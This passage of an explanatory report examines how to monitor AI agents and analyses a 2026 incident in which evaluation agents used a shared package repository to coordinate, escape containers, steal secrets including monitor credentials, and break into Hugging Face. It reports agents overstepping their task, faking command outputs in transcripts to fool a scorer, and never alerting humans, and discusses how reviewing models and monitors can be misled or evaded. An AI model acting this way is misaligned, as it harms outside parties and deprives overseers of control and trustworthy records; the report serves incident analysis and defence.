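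Most operators would therefore use the second model only on events that a cheaper detector has flagged. Suppose it dismisses 95 per cent of the 1,000 false alarms and 10 per cent of the nine true ones. About 50 false alarms and eight true ones remain, which one person could check in about five hours. These error rates are invented, and Bao and colleagues say they have not measured the accuracy of their analysing model. It gave confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90 in their two cases, but a model's stated confidence does not measure its accuracy. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) adds that little research has compared recent models with working security tools on the same events.

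The second model can also make mistakes that a simpler detector can't. The record contains text that the agent wrote or read, and Pirch and colleagues point out that current models can't reliably separate instructions from data. A file that misled the agent might therefore also mislead the second model. The second model may also accept the agent's explanation, as the monitors Anthropic tested did when they missed the Mythos 5 incident. If both models come from the same developer, they may misinterpret the same things.

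Reading the agent's exchanges also creates a privacy problem, because they can include customer data and passwords. The collected records need at least as much protection as the original data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, lists privacy-preserving auditing and a common record format among the field's open problems.

An operator can limit the damage from a wrong verdict by giving the second model no tools and no power to delete records or close an investigation of a serious alarm. The model should receive the system's own events separately from the agent's explanations, and cite the events behind each conclusion so that an analyst can check it. The operator can also plant harmless imitations of attacks among ordinary tasks and count how many the model misses. Planting 100 in a month would give a usable estimate of the miss rate for those kinds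 of attack, whereas waiting for enough real attacks might take years.

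## The OpenAI research environment, May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment used a shared package repository to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes the alerts it received and what its staff decided. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did.

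Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their text. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the history of the alerts comes only from OpenAI.

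### The design

OpenAI's separate containers used internal package mirrors, including Artifactory, a repository that OpenAI hosted itself. Many runs had no direct internet access, and many workloads shared an Artifactory credential by design. According to Wijk and colleagues, the repository did not hide one user's activity from another, and the permissions an agent needed to install packages also let it create folders.

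The repository was therefore a writable shared service on a very large scale. In July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If 10,000 agents can read from and write to one repository, there are almost 100 million one-way routes between them.

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous security work to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

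### What the agents did

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not obtain, so it left a note in the repository asking other agents for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. They did this with the shared credential OpenAI had given them, without having to exploit a flaw. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet indirectly, by making the repository send requests for them. A month later, they gained administrator control of the repository.

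OpenAI rebuilt the repository in early July, but agents had internet access and a new message board by 8 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used credentials that its users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

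Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly.

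In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been looking for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 97 as interested in the scorer, but had little time to check the classifications. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

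### The signals and the decisions

The table follows OpenAI's account. A port sweep is an attempt to contact many network ports to find out which services answer.

| Date | Signal or decision | What staff could learn | What it left out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observed an agent's behaviour. | An agent was using the message board, and there was forbidden internet access. | The number of agents involved and the risk to later runs | OpenAI describes no action at the time. |
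| 27 June | A security tool reported a port sweep. | An ExploitGym run was using the repository to exchange messages and reach other systems. | Agents had gained administrator control the day before. | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The repository failed under heavy agent activity, and monitoring raised an alert. | Someone had administrator control and had added accounts and scripts. | The importance of the messages between agents | Responders took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. |
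| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. | Staff had blocked the known flaw, and three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed on 6 July. | Other flaws remained, and agents could start a new message board. | OpenAI approved the restart. |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool reported unusual identity-related requests from roles linked to the repository. | The activity came from ExploitGym agents. | The connection with Hugging Face | Responders began stopping runs at 17:37. |
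| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. | Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own breach. | The full extent of the intrusion | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked all new ExploitGym runs. |

### Failures to see

OpenAI took nine days to discover that agents had administrator control of the repository. The alert of 27 June came from network traffic, but the responders who investigated it apparently did not find the new accounts. OpenAI found out only after the agents had used the repository so heavily that it stopped working. Agents that made fewer requests might have kept their access for longer.

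OpenAI mentions no internal alert between 5 and 19 July, the longest such gap and a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July, two agents got out of their containers and took control of the virtual machines around them. OpenAI's network controls refused one of these agents a direct connection to the internet, and it then went through the repository instead. The refusal worked as intended and was also a useful warning, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone received that warning.

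The repository held plenty of evidence. The section that contained the main message board had about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of files. In an initial inspection by Wijk and colleagues, fewer than 5 per cent of the rest looked like ordinary package use. Even a count of new folders per hour could have revealed a problem. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. An agent first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers about two days later.

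Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It had cut off the agents' access by the end of 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

### Failures to interpret and respond

Twice, OpenAI's staff had the essential facts but did not act as the facts warranted. The team that observed an agent in late May knew about the message board and the internet access. The staff who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using the repository to communicate and to reach other systems.

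According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or how important it was. They treated the outage as an intrusion into one service and rebuilt that service, which erased the messages only as a side effect. More sensors would not have helped at this point, because other employees already had this information.

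OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. Perhaps a port sweep looks normal in an evaluation that asks agents to attack software, a difficulty Irregular also describes. Stopping that run alone would probably not have prevented the breach, because agents in several training and evaluation runs had used message boards since May, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face started on 7 July or later. It would have been more useful to tell the repository's owners what the agents were doing and to delay further evaluations until agents could no longer write to the repository.

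On 19 July, the first attempts to stop the runs came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud storage service, took control of a server that ran the repository and created a new administrator account. Some of the secrets were credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used them to interfere with the sensors, but the theft shows why monitored systems should not have access to the monitor's credentials.

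In the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that it had shut down every workload using the main model's family by 23 July, but it later found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. To stop a model quickly, an operator needs a complete list of where it is running.

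### Reconstructing the agents' actions

OpenAI had kept transcripts of the agents' reasoning and tool calls, but its monitoring of reasoning had focused mainly on internal coding work rather than research runs. The transcripts were therefore more useful to investigators afterwards than to responders at the time.

Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the flaws involved. These covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for transcripts that mentioned the location of the message board, and found about 1,300, which covered a little over 90 per cent. Searching for use of the shared message board worked much better than searching for known steps in the attack, but investigators had to know about the board first.

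Attribution also depended on the transcripts, because the repository's access records did not reliably show who wrote a message. The agents shared one credential before 5 July, and the later message board did not require one. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced 100 random messages. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for another six.

The agents also had trouble identifying each other. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents published keys that day and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures let readers check that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but did not prove which sandbox an agent was in.

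The transcripts had no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from clock times the agents happened to see, for example in a command's output. In about 139,000 checks, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time. A few were wrong by hours, mostly where an agent had rarely seen the time. An operator who records the time of each tool call avoids this work and can match the calls with network logs.

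Agents also developed ways to make transcripts show one command when they had run another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, include such substitutions. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer. The investigators could not rule out better-hidden cases.

OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This appears to conflict with the false outputs in the transcripts it supplied. The two could be consistent if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after the system stored it, because a log can accurately store a false output. In either case, a transcript alone cannot establish which command an agent ran.

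### Changes to monitoring and response

OpenAI lists its improvements under the heading "Changes made", but describes many of them as still in progress. Four concern monitoring and alerting:

- Every research environment is to have the same basic monitoring of identities, network connections and the systems that control workloads.
- Additional sensors on the hosts are to detect unusual workloads and attempts to gain higher permissions.
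- Tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch, are to reveal intruders, and automated tests are to check regularly that the controls work.
- A company-wide tool is to stop evaluations by workload, agent or task.

The first two changes would address the gaps of late June and July if someone reads the results. Tripwires suit agents with varied tasks particularly well because they don't require a model of normal behaviour. The fourth change addresses the delay in stopping runs.

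OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation runs, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert.

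Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue. In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. If the same deadlines had applied to the alert of 19 July, the pause would have come by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. The rule will interrupt research, and how often depends on the number of false alarms, which OpenAI does not report.

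A new escalation procedure is intended to prevent the communication failures, so that an observation like the one in late May reaches the people responsible for security. It will define which teams must take part, who can pause an experiment or approve its restart, and which kinds of behaviour staff must report, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

Other changes limit what agents can reach. OpenAI is requiring stronger sandboxes for high-risk code and putting separate network controls around the sandbox and around the cluster. It prohibits direct and indirect internet access for these workloads, apart from a cached service for particular needs. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services, and has removed Artifactory from the research environment.

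### Would the production tools have caught it?

OpenAI ran these evaluations without the safeguards in its commercial products, which it argues would have made a large difference. Codex has an optional "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the incident.

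The result is plausible, since many of the agents wrote openly about breaking into outside systems. But OpenAI does not state how many runs it tested, how it defined a dangerous action or how often the reviewer flagged harmless ones. ExploitGym asks agents to carry out attacks, so a reviewer that flagged every attack would detect the incident but make the evaluation impossible. The same objection applies to OpenAI's statement that its production classifiers would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe. The reviewer has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else.

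OpenAI also says that its current monitor of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The company improved its search for this behaviour after studying the incident, so the test shows how well the monitor recognises a known case. Another reason for caution is that people received an alert in June and let the run continue.

Wijk and colleagues did not test any of these claims, though they think the production classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. They had mixed results using GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. It often described events from the agent's point of view, and in one case it described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. An early search for deception also missed the false command outputs. These errors do not contradict OpenAI's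 result, because summarising millions of words is a different task from checking a single tool call. However, they show that a reviewer's errors need to be measured on cases its developer has not already studied.

A separate experiment on prevention found that using the production version of Codex's harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. This suggests that instructions matter a great deal, although OpenAI describes the result as preliminary. Even a small tendency can produce incidents at this scale. If 10 per cent of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack a system outside the task, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 20 agents that would.

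### Poor configuration

Much of the evidence points to ordinary mistakes in the design and operation of the environment. Agents were supposed to be isolated, but they shared a credential and a service they could write to, which was enough to set up the first message board. OpenAI removed the shared credential and restricted requests to the repository within about a day of the July alert, so it could have done both earlier. On 19 July, agents took control of a server through a Linux kernel flaw that was already public. They also recovered a signing key from a part of the repository that anyone in the environment could read.

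ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* mentions alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study. OpenAI has since conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI repaired the known faults in July, but the agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild, which this explanation does not easily account for.

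### Unknown flaws and unexpected coordination

In its own explanation, OpenAI emphasises more what it could not have known. In July, it described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said the models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the repository. The August report adds that agents coordinated in ways the company had not expected.

The unknown flaws were real, and OpenAI reported several to JFrog, which develops Artifactory, and worked with it to reproduce them and test the fixes. Operators could not have patched these flaws before someone found them. Wijk and colleagues confirm that coordination gave the agents abilities they would probably have lacked alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, and the results stayed on the board after those agents had stopped.

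An unknown flaw in the repository gave the agents access to the open internet only because the repository could contact arbitrary outside addresses. A separate firewall that restricted it to a few package registries would have left the agents with far fewer destinations. The coordination was also no longer unexpected by July, since two groups of OpenAI employees had already observed it. The unknown flaw explains how the agents got out after the rebuild, but not why a single compromised service gave them so much access, or why the evaluations restarted while agents could still write to it.

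### A problem beyond security controls

Cotra told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months, and that agents with the same motives will keep looking for weaknesses. She wants developers, researchers and governments to work on training models that do not try to cheat, and to agree on minimum standards.

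The agents' behaviour supports her concern about motives. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none in which an agent tried to. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded these attempts.

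Hugging Face ended the agents' access on 13 July by replacing credentials and closing their route into its systems. Some agents then waited for the service to return. Activity had already fallen sharply because many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them but do not know the cause. It is therefore uncertain how much further the attack would have gone.

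In the September case, a research agent reached an outside chatbot through name lookups. This fits both Cotra's argument and the configuration explanation, because the agent looked for a gap and found one the operator had left.

Of the three explanations, poor configuration is the most useful to an operator, because it identifies faults that existing methods could have corrected before the breach. Cotra's argument concerns what will happen after operators have corrected them. This incident cannot settle her argument, because the agents never faced an environment with separate network limits, private credentials and a read-only repository.

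The incident also can't show how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. These agents had attack tasks, reduced safeguards and very large computing budgets, and about a fifth of the tasks may have had no solution. An agent that summarises sales orders works under few of those conditions. OpenAI didn't run a comparison group without the message board, so nobody can measure how much the board contributed.

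OpenAI's planned automated attacks on its own environment could supply some of the missing evidence. If the company ran each new model against the same hardened environment and published both the escapes and the successful defences, outsiders could see whether the defences were keeping pace with the models.
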